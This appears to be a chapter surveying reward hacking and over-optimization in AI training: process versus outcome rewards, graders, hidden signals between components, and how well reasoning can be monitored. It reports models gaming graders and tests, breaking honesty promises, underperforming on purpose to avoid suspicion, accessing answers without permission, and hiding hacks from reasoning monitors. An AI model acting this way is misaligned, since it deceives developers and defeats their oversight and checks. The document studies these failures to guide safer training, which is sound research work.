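DeepSeek's own example of reward hacking involved a learned outcome reward. The finished R1 also had to answer everyday requests, which no rule can grade, so DeepSeek trained a reward model to score how helpful the final response was. The helpfulness score kept rising while the model's results on Codeforces, a set of programming contests, got worse. DeepSeek therefore used such rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final training stage.

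R1's training also kept a component target. R1-Zero often mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, so DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. In a test on a smaller model, this reward kept the language consistent but slightly lowered coding scores. DeepSeek kept the reward despite the lower scores because people found the output easier to read, and readability was a part of V that answer checking did not measure.

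### Step rewards in video editing

In October 2026, an experiment compared outcome and process rewards on much longer tasks than a mathematics problem. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, trained an agent to edit film trailers. They made 797 tasks from 49 films and their released trailers, and kept the 81 tasks from six of the films for testing. The tasks follow the stages of a human editor's work:

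- Content Selection: choose the right shots from a set of candidates. A program compares the choice with the real trailer.
- Narrative Sequencing: put shuffled shots in order. A program compares the order with the real one.
- Rough Cut: decide where each shot starts and ends. A program supplies 40% of the score and a model that acts as a judge supplies 60%.
- Fine Cut: add sound and transitions. The judge supplies the whole score.

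The agent was Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with nine billion parameters, and each version trained for 50 updates. In two versions, a second model also scored every turn. One kept the process weight λ at 0.5 throughout. The other kept it at 0.5 until update 20 and then reduced it to zero by update 30. Scores run from 0 to 1:

| Training | Content Selection | Narrative Sequencing | Rough Cut | Fine Cut | Overall |
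|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.657 | 0.303 | 0.205 | 0.152 | 0.284 |
| Outcome reward only | 0.821 | 0.500 | 0.356 | 0.201 | 0.413 |
| Fixed process reward added | 0.482 | about 0.46 | 0.276 | 0.239 | 0.334 |
| Process reward phased out | 0.804 | 0.552 | 0.348 | 0.293 | 0.447 |

The value of 0.46 follows from the overall average and the other three scores.

With the fixed process reward, step scores kept rising, but after update 30 the outcome scores fell. The step judge favored careful behavior such as looking at the footage and reconsidering earlier choices. The agent learned to do so much of this that it often ran out of time before delivering an edit:

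| Training | Turns per task | Tool calls | Images viewed | Attempts cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.7 | 61.4 | 32.2 | 1.5% |
| Outcome reward only | 45.1 | 52.2 | 84.2 | 0.3% |
| Fixed process reward added | 82.4 | 165.8 | 143.6 | 44.1% |
| Process reward phased out | 56.9 | 99.5 | 129.8 | 6.2% |

This is over-optimization of a component target. Looking at footage is useful up to a point, and outcome training alone more than doubled the number of images viewed. But the agent kept receiving the fixed reward for looking at footage after doing so had stopped helping. In Content Selection, its final score was far below its untrained score and about the same as the 0.478 it would have received for choosing every candidate shot.

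Fine Cut was the exception, because even the fixed process reward beat outcome reward alone there. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is because Fine Cut attempts are long and mix good and bad turns, which a single outcome score cannot tell apart. They had the step judge label the untrained agent's turns, and computed

mixing = 2 × min(good turns, bad turns) / (good turns + bad turns)

The result was 0.65 for Fine Cut and between 0.30 and 0.39 for the other tasks. The explanation fits, though it relies on the same judge that supplied the process reward.

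The Fine Cut result also needs some caution. It accounts for almost 90% of the overall advantage of phasing out the process reward, and Fine Cut is the only task with no score from a fixed program. The outcome judge was Gemini 3.1 Pro and the step judge was Gemini 3.8 Flash. Zhao and colleagues deliberately used different models, but related models may favor similar outputs, as happened with COMET and XCOMET in translation. Human editors could settle whether the sound and transitions were better by comparing a sample of the finished cuts. Zhao and colleagues repeated the evaluation four times, but this does not show how much the results would vary between training runs.

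A third kind of training set a target for every word. The agent learned to imitate a frozen copy of itself that had received extra information. When the copy had the reference answers, the overall score was 0.277, slightly below the score without training. When it had suggestions for each turn, the score fell to 0.044, and the agent took only about 12 turns per task. More detailed feedback therefore does not guarantee better results.

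The schedule for phasing out the process reward was based on how training failed with a fixed λ. Other developers can set their own schedule by plotting step scores and outcome scores together and reducing λ when the outcome scores stop rising.

### When outcome reward alone did worse

Other experiments support keeping some step rewards throughout training. In *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026) trained agents to analyze data by writing and running code, with a reward that weighted the final answer and the average step score equally. The resulting agent answered 78.73% of the questions in the DABench benchmark and 64.84% in TableBench, more than an agent trained on outcomes alone. The outcome-only agent stopped improving after about 200 training steps, when its attempts had become too similar. As in the advertising problem in decision-focused learning, the extra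 target helped the search find a better value of L.

The choice of step judge mattered a great deal. Qiu and colleagues first tested existing process reward models, most of them built for mathematics. These models gave very low scores to harmless exploration, such as guessing a column name, getting an error message and correcting the guess. They also missed silent errors, where code runs without an error message but produces a wrong result. With one large reward model, stronger selection on the step scores lowered accuracy on a data-analysis benchmark, from 31.3% when choosing from 8 attempts to 29.1% when choosing from 16.

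Qiu and colleagues built a smaller judge that could run code to check a result and gave half marks for mistakes the agent could still correct. On the same benchmark, its accuracy rose from 39.8% with 8 attempts to 40.9% with 16. Majority voting, a much simpler method, scored 38.0% with 16 attempts, about three points lower.

In mathematics, a learned judge has even beaten exact answer checking as a reward. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter model both ways. The model averaged 47.4% accuracy on six tests when rewarded by a judge that examined every step and then gave one verdict, and 43.9% when rewarded for matching the known answer. The judge had no access to the answers, but it plausibly did better because it could reject solutions that reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. On two of the six tests, however, the difference was a single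 problem out of 30.

The same experiments also produced clear cases of reward hacking. Rahman and colleagues tried paying for individual steps as well as for the verdict:

reward = 0.4 × (share of steps judged correct) + 0.6 × (1 if the verdict is "correct", otherwise 0)

Under one reward formula, a wrong solution with one bad step out of four scores 0.30, but the same solution scores 0.38 if the model splits the sound part into 19 small steps. The model learned to pad its solutions, and accuracy was lower than with any of the other formulas. Under another formula, it merged everything into one step. Without strict rules on format, it also learned to distract the judge with unrelated solved material, which got full marks while accuracy on the real problems fell almost to zero. When the reward was for agreement among the model's own answers, the model was giving the same wrong answer every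 time after 150 training steps.

A developer can limit padding by rewarding steps only when the final answer is right. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*, used such a rule on artificial logic puzzles. A wrong answer earned nothing, a right answer earned 0.2, and a fully correct line of reasoning added 0.8. This rule removes the reward for impressive work that ends in failure, but it also removes credit for good steps in failed attempts, which was a large part of the case for process rewards. Zhu and colleagues studied which puzzles to train on and did not compare this rule with outcome reward alone.

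### Gaming of tests and graders

Most of these comparisons use the final score to decide which reward was better, so they assume the final score is sound. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* divides exploitation of such scores into four levels. A model can add features that graders like, such as length. It can find a shortcut to the right answer without doing the work. It can learn the blind spots of a particular judge. A model with tools can also interfere with the tests, logs or other channels people use to check its work.

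The last of these was rarely possible for a model that only wrote text, but it is a real possibility for an agent with tools, as in the example of the power company's simulator.

Researchers documented such behavior in several leading models in 2025 and 2026. The most detailed figures come from Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a July 2026 study by the safety organization Apollo Research and OpenAI. They examined versions of o3 saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They also summarized what Anthropic had reported about its Claude models:

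| Model | Behavior | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two training versions of o3 | Reasoned in writing about the grader | 30–32% of attempts |
| Two training versions of o3 | Took a final action aimed at the grader | 39–42% of attempts |
| Two training versions of o3 | Looked for the grading program or opened it | Up to a third of attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Showed internal signs of thinking about grading without writing about it | About 5% of sampled training episodes |

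The o3 figures don't estimate how often people encounter this behavior in a finished product, because they come from tests designed to reveal it and from versions that OpenAI did not release. Released models also do it. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an organization that tests AI models. The model used its intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests, and METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In another case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos gained access to the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score might have looked suspicious.

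### Whether training teaches models to follow the grader

A model can earn high rewards because it tries to do what its developers want, or because it tries to please whatever scores it. The two look identical as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior depends on its beliefs about the grader, and they found a way to measure this:

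1. Make two copies of a model.
2. Train the first copy on thousands of invented documents, such as articles and memos, which state that the grader rewards one behavior and that the developers prefer the opposite.
3. Train the second copy on similar documents with the preferences swapped.
4. Give both copies the same tasks and compare what they do.

The documents have to describe both preferences, because a well-meaning model that read only about the grader's might assume that users wanted the same thing. The researchers could have stated the grader's preference in the prompt instead, but capable models often recognize that as a test. To check the method, they trained three models, one to please the grader, one the users and one the developers. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

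In the most striking experiment, the model had promised to be honest but could finish a programming task only by breaking the promise:

| Version of o3 | Promise broken if the grader rewards finishing | Promise broken if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke its promise at close to this 87% rate before it had read any documents, so the main change was in the other condition, where believing that the grader rewarded honesty made the model honest. A developer who saw only the honest behavior would probably have judged the model trustworthy.

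The trend also appeared in harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 programming evaluations, later versions of o3 sided more with the grader against users, developers or an invented European law. When the documents set two of those other parties against each other, the models' preference between them stayed roughly flat or changed much less. The trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others, and the researchers could not rule out that some other feature of the documents influenced the models.

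Reward hacking and reward-seeking seem to reinforce each other. Højmark and colleagues also tested gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and found that its shift toward the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in a version trained to cheat on tests.

Højmark and colleagues expect further reinforcement learning to make models more reward-seeking, because working out what the grader rewards scores well in many environments. They also argue that training on a wider range of tasks is not enough to prevent this, since a competent reward-seeker may score just as well as a model that does what its developers intend.

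Højmark and colleagues did not compare models trained on steps with models trained on outcomes, so none of this shows that process rewards would have prevented the problem. Process rewards also rely on a grader. Some process methods, such as MONA, limit what a model can gain from planning several steps ahead, but the model could still learn to please the person or program that approves each step.

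### What exact checkers leave out

A natural response to reward hacking is to use rewards that cannot be fooled. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that learned step judges bring back the gameability that exact outcome checks had removed, and replaces them with programs that check whether each step has the required form. Fixed programs do avoid one serious fault of learned judges, which is that a strange input can produce an absurdly high score. But the gaming of tests by coding agents shows that exact outcome checks had not removed the problem altogether. Much depends on what the program verifies:

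| Checker | What it establishes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Answer matching | The answer equals the reference | Whether the reasoning is sound |
| Unit tests | The code works on the tested inputs | Other inputs, security and readability |
| Form checks on steps | Each step has the right type of input and output | Whether the step is true or useful |
| Proof checker | Every inference follows from the stated assumptions | Whether the formal statement is the intended one |

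Proof checkers come closest to an objective without a Goodhart effect. A program such as Lean checks every inference in a proof written in a formal language. If the theorem is stated correctly and the checker works properly, any proof it accepts is correct, no matter how many candidates the model tried. With a learned reward model, trying more candidates can turn up a false proof that happens to score well.

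The remaining gap comes mostly from translating ordinary mathematics into the formal statement. Suppose someone wants a theorem about a class of functions, but the formal version mistakenly covers only functions that are both positive and negative everywhere. No such functions exist, so any conclusion about them follows, and the checker correctly accepts a worthless proof. A mathematician still has to read the statement, though that is far less work than reading the proof.

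Most reasoning is not written in a formal language, so applying the proof checker more widely means using a learned judge again. *LeanPRM* uses the proof checker to label steps, then trains a model on those labels to assess proofs in ordinary English. The labels are more reliable than another model's judgments, but the trained verifier can still be wrong about proofs unlike its training examples, and training a model against it will encourage such proofs.

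Unit tests are exact in a weaker sense, because they give the correct result for the inputs they cover, but a program can pass them and fail on other inputs. Developers can measure this by keeping some tests out of training. Suppose an agent starts by passing 50% of both sets and ends by passing 95% of the training tests and 80% of the held-out tests. The proxy gap is then 15 percentage points, although the agent has improved substantially on both sets. The comparison works only if the agent cannot read or alter either set.

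Even a perfect checker's results cannot show a developer whether a model is reward-seeking, because a model whose goal is a valid proof will submit the same proof as one whose goal is the checker's approval. Their behavior may differ on work that no program can check, such as a research report, where a convincing error could earn approval. So a developer who trains an agent on proofs and unit tests but sells it for writing research reports has to test it on reports and have experts check the claims and sources.

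## Checking what components do after end-to-end training

Developers often spot reward hacking by looking at what passes between components. When the question-answering program guesses a name, the final answer looks normal, but the selector's passages contain nothing to support it. This check works only while the selector still picks passages for their relevance. If the generator can use an odd choice of passages as a signal, end-to-end training will reinforce that use, whether or not people can understand the signal.

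A component that loses its old role may still serve the goal, so the loss is not in itself a Goodhart effect. But it leaves developers with fewer ways to notice one.

### MuZero's internal model

Ought's example of lost meaning was the game-playing system MuZero. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built it from three networks:

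- The representation network turns the current board or screen into a set of numbers, the hidden state.
- The dynamics network takes a hidden state and a possible move, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state.
- The prediction network estimates from a hidden state which moves are good and how much reward will follow.

MuZero chooses a move by searching through sequences of imagined moves. Training improves its predictions over five imagined steps, and its hidden states don't have to represent the board. MuZero still matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi, even though AlphaZero had the rules built in.

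*Visualizing MuZero Models* (de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues, 2021) compared two ways of computing the hidden state for the same moment in a simple driving task. One encodes each real situation as it occurs. The other encodes only the starting situation and uses the dynamics network to predict the later hidden states. The two methods produced paths through completely different regions, so the hidden states did not have one consistent meaning. They did keep some meaning, because the encoded states largely preserved the layout of the car's real positions and speeds.

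*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) compares search using MuZero's learned dynamics model with the same search using the true one. It also tests search without the suggestions from the policy part of the prediction network, which normally steer the search toward promising moves. Without the suggestions, search with the learned model failed completely in two of three environments, and in the third it did much worse than search with the true model. With them, the learned model improved play in two environments. It was most accurate for moves that MuZero was already likely to make, and the suggestions kept the search among those moves.

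A developer who extracted this model and used it as a general simulator would therefore get poor predictions, even though the whole system plays well. Jinke He and colleagues also replaced MuZero's value estimates with random play, which made the search rely more on the model. The size of the problem depends on the game. In Go, Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero's search kept up with AlphaZero's even with about 100 times the thinking time used in training.

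Another way to inspect the model is to train a decoder that turns hidden states back into pictures. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) got accurate Go boards for the first few imagined moves and blurred ones after 20. In the video game Breakout, the decoder could not show the ball. The hidden state may have lacked the ball, or the decoder may have failed to find it. The decoder's loss also helped train MuZero, so the hidden states of a MuZero trained without it may be harder to decode. Adding the decoder had no consistent effect on playing strength.

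### A hidden signal in generated maps

A component can look as though it is doing its job while also passing information that nobody can see. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, found this in a system that converts images from one type to another. They trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. Network F turns a photograph x into a map, and network G turns a map y into a photograph. Two further networks judge whether the results look like real maps and photographs. A shared loss rewards accurate round trips:

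reconstruction loss = ‖G(F(x)) − x‖ + ‖F(G(y)) − y‖

Maps leave out details such as roof colors and individual trees, so an ordinary map doesn't contain enough information to reconstruct a photograph perfectly. Yet the reconstructed photographs were nearly identical to the originals. In one case, a pattern of black dots on a white roof reappeared exactly, although the map showed that area as plain gray.

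Chu and colleagues tested where the information was:

- They added noise to the map. A change of about 3 brightness levels out of 256, too faint to see, altered the reconstruction almost as much as stronger noise did. Saving the map as a compressed JPEG file destroyed the reconstruction.
- They added smoother noise, which varied gradually across the image. This had little effect, so most of the information was in fine detail and not in the visible map.
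- They edited a tree into a photograph at one of two places and recorded how the map changed each time. Adding both changes to the original map made G produce a photograph with both trees.
- They searched for small changes that would make G produce a photograph of their choice. Such changes existed for virtually any starting map. The changes needed became smaller as training went on, which indicates that G was adapting to read faint signals.

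In this system, the component target for the map was that it look real, and F met it. A component target therefore doesn't rule out hidden signaling if it covers only appearance. Chu and colleagues proposed giving the map a spare channel so that the extra information would not have to be hidden in the picture. *StegoGAN* (2024) later used the hidden signal to translate between kinds of images that do not match one to one.

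### Concepts that carry extra information

Concept bottleneck models are classifiers designed to be readable. A bird classifier of this kind might first estimate features such as wing color and beak shape, then name the species from those estimates alone. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes three ways to train the two components:

- Independent training teaches the classifier from the true concept labels.
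- Sequential training finishes the concept predictor first, then teaches the classifier from its predictions.
- Joint training improves both at once on a weighted sum of their losses, so it is partly joint training in the sense used here.

Under joint training, the loss for naming the species also shapes the concept estimates, and it rewards any information that helps. Suppose the estimated probability of a red wing is 0.91 for one species and 0.94 for another. Both mean "yes" to a reader, but the classifier can tell the species apart by the second decimal. Researchers call this concept leakage. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures it as

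leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

where H is the remaining uncertainty about the species y, c is the set of yes-or-no concepts, and ĉ is the set of estimated probabilities. If the yes-or-no concepts leave two equally likely species and the decimals settle which it is, the leakage is one bit.

Leakage also makes corrections unreliable. If someone changes 0.91 to 1 because the wing is red, they also erase the leaked signal. Losing that signal, which is unrelated to wings, may change the species the classifier predicts.

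Mahinpei and colleagues found in 2021 that leakage occurs under sequential training as well as joint training, because the classifier can still learn to use the decimals in the predicted concept values. Independent training removes that opportunity because the classifier trains only on true concept labels.

A partial remedy is to round the estimates to yes or no, as in models that *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) reports that leakage is weaker with yes-or-no concepts but persists. For example, a predictor could mark "webbed feet" on a species that has none, and the classifier could learn to recognize the species from that error.

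A low leakage score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured how much more the predicted concepts revealed about the label than the true concepts would. In one training run each, an ordinary concept bottleneck scored 0.052 and a design called ECBM scored 0.002. ECBM scored low because it predicts the label from the image, not from its concepts, so reading the concepts would not show how it reached its decision. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) counts such bypasses as a form of leakage.

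*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a different test, which retrains the model after shuffling the concept labels among the images so that they carry no information about the image or its class. If the retrained model still classifies well, information is leaking in by some route other than the concept labels. The paper's own design showed no sign of leakage, while an older one, LF-CBM, leaked strongly. This test requires another training run, and it evaluates the training method more than the finished model.

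### Written reasoning under outcome rewards

A language model's written reasoning is also an intermediate output. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) points out that training shapes this reasoning to help produce a high-reward answer, while a monitor later uses it to look for misbehavior. Text suited to the first purpose won't necessarily suit the second.

Reasoning text has so far been useful but incomplete. Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026) summarizes two results from 2025. In OpenAI's research, an agent sometimes quit tests early so that they seemed to pass. A monitor that saw only the agent's actions caught 60% of these cases, while one that also read its reasoning caught 95%. In Anthropic's research, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answers to match planted hints, but on average it acknowledged the hint in its reasoning only one time in four.

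Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, tested whether outcome rewards alone make reasoning less open. They trained two small models for 800 steps with rewards only for accuracy and format. They then planted hints in test questions and had another model read the reasoning to judge whether the hint had influenced the answer. Their score is

(share of influenced answers flagged) × (share of other answers cleared)

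A monitor that guessed at random would score 0.25, and one that got 80% right in both groups would score 0.64. The table averages the changes for the two models:

| Training data | Best gain in first 300 steps | Further change in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| All subjects | +0.15 | +0.09 |
| Instruction following | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| Code | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Mathematics | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | +0.06 | 0.00 |

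In these experiments, openness usually rose early in training with outcome rewards, then stalled or slipped. The early figures are somewhat inflated because they come from the best checkpoint in the period, which may have scored highest partly by chance. Xiong and colleagues also found little sign that the answers had come to depend more on the reasoning. They attribute the gains mainly to more uniform responses and more attention to the question. Results from two small models cannot settle what happens in the much longer training runs of leading laboratories.

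A reward can affect openness even when it doesn't include openness as a criterion. Anwar and colleagues trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to reach correct answers with shorter reasoning. After 200 steps, a judge's score for how complete and legible the reasoning was on a set of hard science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The decline was small, but the training was also short.

### When a penalty reaches the reasoning

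*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes what happened when Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes more details from Google's safety report. The 61% refers to how often hacking-related terms appeared, while features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. If those features are a fair count of hacks, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end. Silent hacks rose from about 11 to 46, while openly mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80. A developer who tracked only the terms would have seen a large improvement while the hacking got worse.

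In a comparable Google run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grader, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions in the affected run. That run was small and not part of any production model, so the exact percentages may not carry over to larger runs.

OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (March 2025) found that adding a monitor of agents' reasoning to the reward could make the agents more capable and better aligned when optimization was weak. According to Naru News, agents in further experiments of this kind cheated less but did not stop, and they no longer mentioned cheating in their reasoning.

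### Unsupervised outputs and new proxies

If the reward doesn't depend on an intermediate output, nothing in training preserves that output's meaning. But penalizing what the output contains makes the monitor's verdict a component target, which the model can meet by writing something else. The evidence so far favors leaving written reasoning out of the reward, because direct penalties have repeatedly led to concealment, while the outcome-only experiments found no comparable collapse.

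Some researchers reward models for disclosing what influenced their answers instead of punishing bad content. In *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026), one judge checks whether a planted influence changed the answer, without seeing the reasoning. Another checks whether the reasoning cites that influence, without seeing the answer. Training penalizes any mismatch, so a model can't earn the reward by citing every possible influence. But the method covers only influences the developers thought to plant, and the judges are still proxies.

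Anwar and colleagues avoid using a monitor. They reward reasoning that makes the model's own output easier to predict:

reward = log(probability of the output given its own reasoning / average probability given each sampled reasoning)

divided by the length of the output. Suppose the model attempts a task four times, and one output has a probability of 0.8 given its own reasoning and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 given the other three. The average is 0.3, so the reward before dividing by length is log(0.8/0.3), or about 0.98. Generic reasoning that would fit any output earns nothing.

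A model could raise this reward with a private code, much as F and G did with their maps. Anwar and colleagues therefore limit how far training can change the outputs that follow from a given piece of reasoning. They tested this on a seven-billion-parameter model that had learned to cheat on programming tests while evading a monitor:

| Version | Cheating caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Before the remedy | 1.4% | 2.9% |
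| Reward without the limit | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Reward with the limit | 37.4% | 3.9% |

When training rewarded longer reasoning instead, the monitor caught only 3.9% of the cheating, so length explains little of the gain. Even with the limit, the monitor missed more than 60% of the cheating. The limit also discourages a private code but doesn't prevent one, and Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that no training objective can guarantee that a model won't manipulate its reasoning.

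Developers can also use probes, small classifiers that detect reward hacking from a model's internal activity, as Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes. Probes don't depend on what the model writes. This may matter more if models do less of their reasoning in text. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra can reason partly outside the usual written sequence. A probe would become another proxy if developers trained a model to avoid triggering it.

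### Practical checks and their limits

Several of these experiments suggest checks that a developer can run on other systems:

| Check | What the developer does | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Test alone | Scores the component on its old target | A lower score may reflect a useful adaptation, and a good one can coexist with hidden signals |
| Swap | Replaces the component with a separately trained version | The next component may simply be unused to the new format |
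| Disturb | Rounds, compresses, reorders or paraphrases the output while keeping its visible meaning | The change may remove real content or leave the hidden signal intact |
| Edit | Changes the visible meaning and sees whether the final result follows | The next component may recover the original meaning from another input |

The checks are more informative together. Suppose end-to-end training raises the question-answering program's F1 from 0.60 to 0.72, but pairing the new selector with the old generator gives only 0.55. The two components now depend on each other, though the swap doesn't show how. The developer then shuffles the order of the selected passages. F1 drops by 0.01 for the old pair and 0.11 for the new pair, so the new generator relies on the order.

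That could be harmless, since the selector may be putting the most useful passages first. To find out, the developer has people sort the same passages by usefulness. If F1 returns to 0.72, the selector was probably sorting by usefulness too. If it stays near 0.61, the order conveys some other information, and the developer should compare cases where the selector used different orders for similar questions. These numbers are invented.

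As with translation metrics, a monitor used to choose which version to release is no longer an independent check. Developers therefore need a different monitor, or a set of human-reviewed cases, that they don't use to make that choice.

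## Limiting over-optimization with partly joint training

A developer who finds a bad component target can use partly joint training instead of training everything on the final objective alone. This approach can correct the component targets, leave some components untrained on the final objective, or stop training before the objective's faults do much damage. Phasing out a process reward, as in the film-trailer experiment, is a similar compromise.

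### Learning component targets from the final objective

Wu, Sarthi and colleagues (2025), in *OPTIMAS*, replace each hand-chosen component target with a learned one. Component k gets its own reward model rₖ, which scores an output y given the component's input x. The scores should meet a condition called local–global alignment. For any two outputs y⁺ and y⁻,

if rₖ(x, y⁺) ≥ rₖ(x, y⁻), then E[L | y⁺] ≥ E[L | y⁻]

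Here E[L | y] is the average final score when component k outputs y and the later components run as usual. The ranking test for word error rate checked an existing target for the same property. Optimas trains the target to have it:

1. Run the system up to component k and sample two different outputs.
2. Run the later components several times on each output and average the final scores. The output with the higher average becomes y⁺.
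3. Train rₖ on many such pairs with the loss −log σ(rₖ(x, y⁺) − rₖ(x, y⁻)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ). If rₖ puts the better output ahead by 2, the loss is 0.13. If it puts the worse one ahead by 2, the loss is 2.13.
4. Pick a component at random and improve it on its own reward. Reinforcement learning adjusts trainable weights, and a search over candidates adjusts prompts and settings.
5. Run the whole system on a small validation set, and accept the change only if the average final score rises.
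6. After an accepted change, collect new pairs and update the reward models, because the other components may now need different outputs.

This saves money because step 4 doesn't run the whole system. For a product recommender, Optimas needed about 310 full runs: 120 to train the reward models, 100 to update them and 93 for validation.

Wu and colleagues tested Optimas on five systems. The last column shows how often the learned rewards put two outputs in the right order:

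| System | Unoptimized | Best alternative | Optimas | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product recommendation (accuracy) | 21.21 | 21.89 | 24.24 | 84.93% |
| Medical questions (accuracy) | 57.46 | 67.93 | 69.13 | 65.28% |
| Biomedical search (ranking score) | 40.73 | 41.40 | 50.54 | 76.64% |
| HotpotQA (F1) | 33.80 | 44.90 | 50.48 | 72.40% |
| Code generation (pass rate) | 36.67 | 36.67 | 38.92 | 90.57% |

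They report an average relative gain of 11.92% over the best baseline, but their calculation does not use the best baseline for recommendation and code. Using the best baseline in every case lowers the average to about 10.6%. The recommendation test had 99 users and the code test had 70 tasks, so those leads are about two users and two tasks. The leads in biomedical search and HotpotQA are more convincing, although each of those tests had only about 100 questions.

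The alignment condition holds only approximately. The learned rewards ordered about 78% of pairs correctly on average, compared with 49.5%, no better than chance, for a general-purpose language model acting as judge. The acceptance check catches some of the mistakes caused by misordering, but it used only 20 examples, so one lucky example can raise a pass-or-fail score by five percentage points.

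Optimas can also stop too early. Under the assumptions of its convergence proof, it reaches a point where no change to a single component would raise L. If a new document format helps only once the generator has learned to read it, neither the format change nor the generator change passes the check alone. End-to-end training could in principle find both changes together.

The method removes the mismatch between component targets and L, but it copies any mismatch between L and V into every component. On HotpotQA, the learned reward for the answer generator favored short outputs, and the optimized prompt limited their length. Wu and colleagues attribute this to F1, which penalizes extra words. Short answers may suit many users, but nobody had asked users whether they wanted them. The method would teach components to guess in the same way. Whenever guessing raised the average F1, step 2 would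 label a guessed name as the better output, and the change would pass the acceptance check. A developer can look for such preferences by altering an output, such as by padding it, and checking how the component reward changes.

### Replacing later rewards with approval

Some components can raise L by changing how the system scores later work. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe a method from Google DeepMind that removes the incentive to do this. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains step i on

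reward for step i + rewards for all later steps

whereas MONA trains it on

reward for step i + the overseer's approval of step i

The overseer, a person or a model, estimates how useful each step will be without seeing what the agent did next. The agent can still learn long plans, but only ones made up of steps whose value the overseer recognizes. Process rewards alone don't impose this limit, because later rewards usually still train earlier steps. An agent can then learn steps that look good and also set up a later exploit.

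In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A judge checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the problem. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write simple tests that bad code could pass, so it earned a high reward even though its code did poorly on held-out tests. The model trained with MONA earned a lower reward and wrote better code.

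In another experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten text alone. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Ordinary training produced a hidden signal like the one in the CycleGAN maps. The rewritten text described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and the second step used this difference to make the decision. With MONA, changing the nationality had no such effect, and the model scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

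The model still encoded nationality indirectly in a run where the team accidentally rewarded mentioning it, so the penalty for mentioning nationality did not cause the concealment. Farquhar and colleagues think the original model already tended not to mention nationality, and that this shaped what it could discover during training.

In these two experiments, MONA is close to separate training with one model in both roles, because no reward from the second step reaches the first. It therefore gives up some of the coordination that end-to-end training offers. For example, the loan model received no reward for including useful facts in its summary. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2025), co-author David Lindner explained that the applications were short enough for the model to repeat everything relevant. He expected performance to drop if the applications were long and the summary's length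 was limited.

Agents trained this way also miss good strategies that the overseer doesn't recognize. Farquhar and colleagues cited Move 37 as an example, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016 and top players first took for a blunder. But they also proved that if approval equals the future reward an expert would earn, and training works perfectly, the agent earns at least as much as the expert. Even so, they advised developers of early-2025 systems to try better monitoring before MONA.

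### How approval can be wrong

MONA doesn't prevent cheating that takes a single step. The coding model could write a program that recognizes each test input and returns the expected answer. An overseer has to catch that directly, which is easier when the steps are small.

Approval also stops protecting the system if it depends on outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model decide each rewritten loan application and used the result as the approval score, and the hidden nationality signal came back. A prediction market could fail in a similar way, because traders who noticed the signal would correctly forecast a high reward. Daniel Filan, host of AXRP, argued that the most dangerous overseer can foresee a good result but not the bad way it will come about. Lindner agreed that this could happen but thought it less likely than the alternatives.

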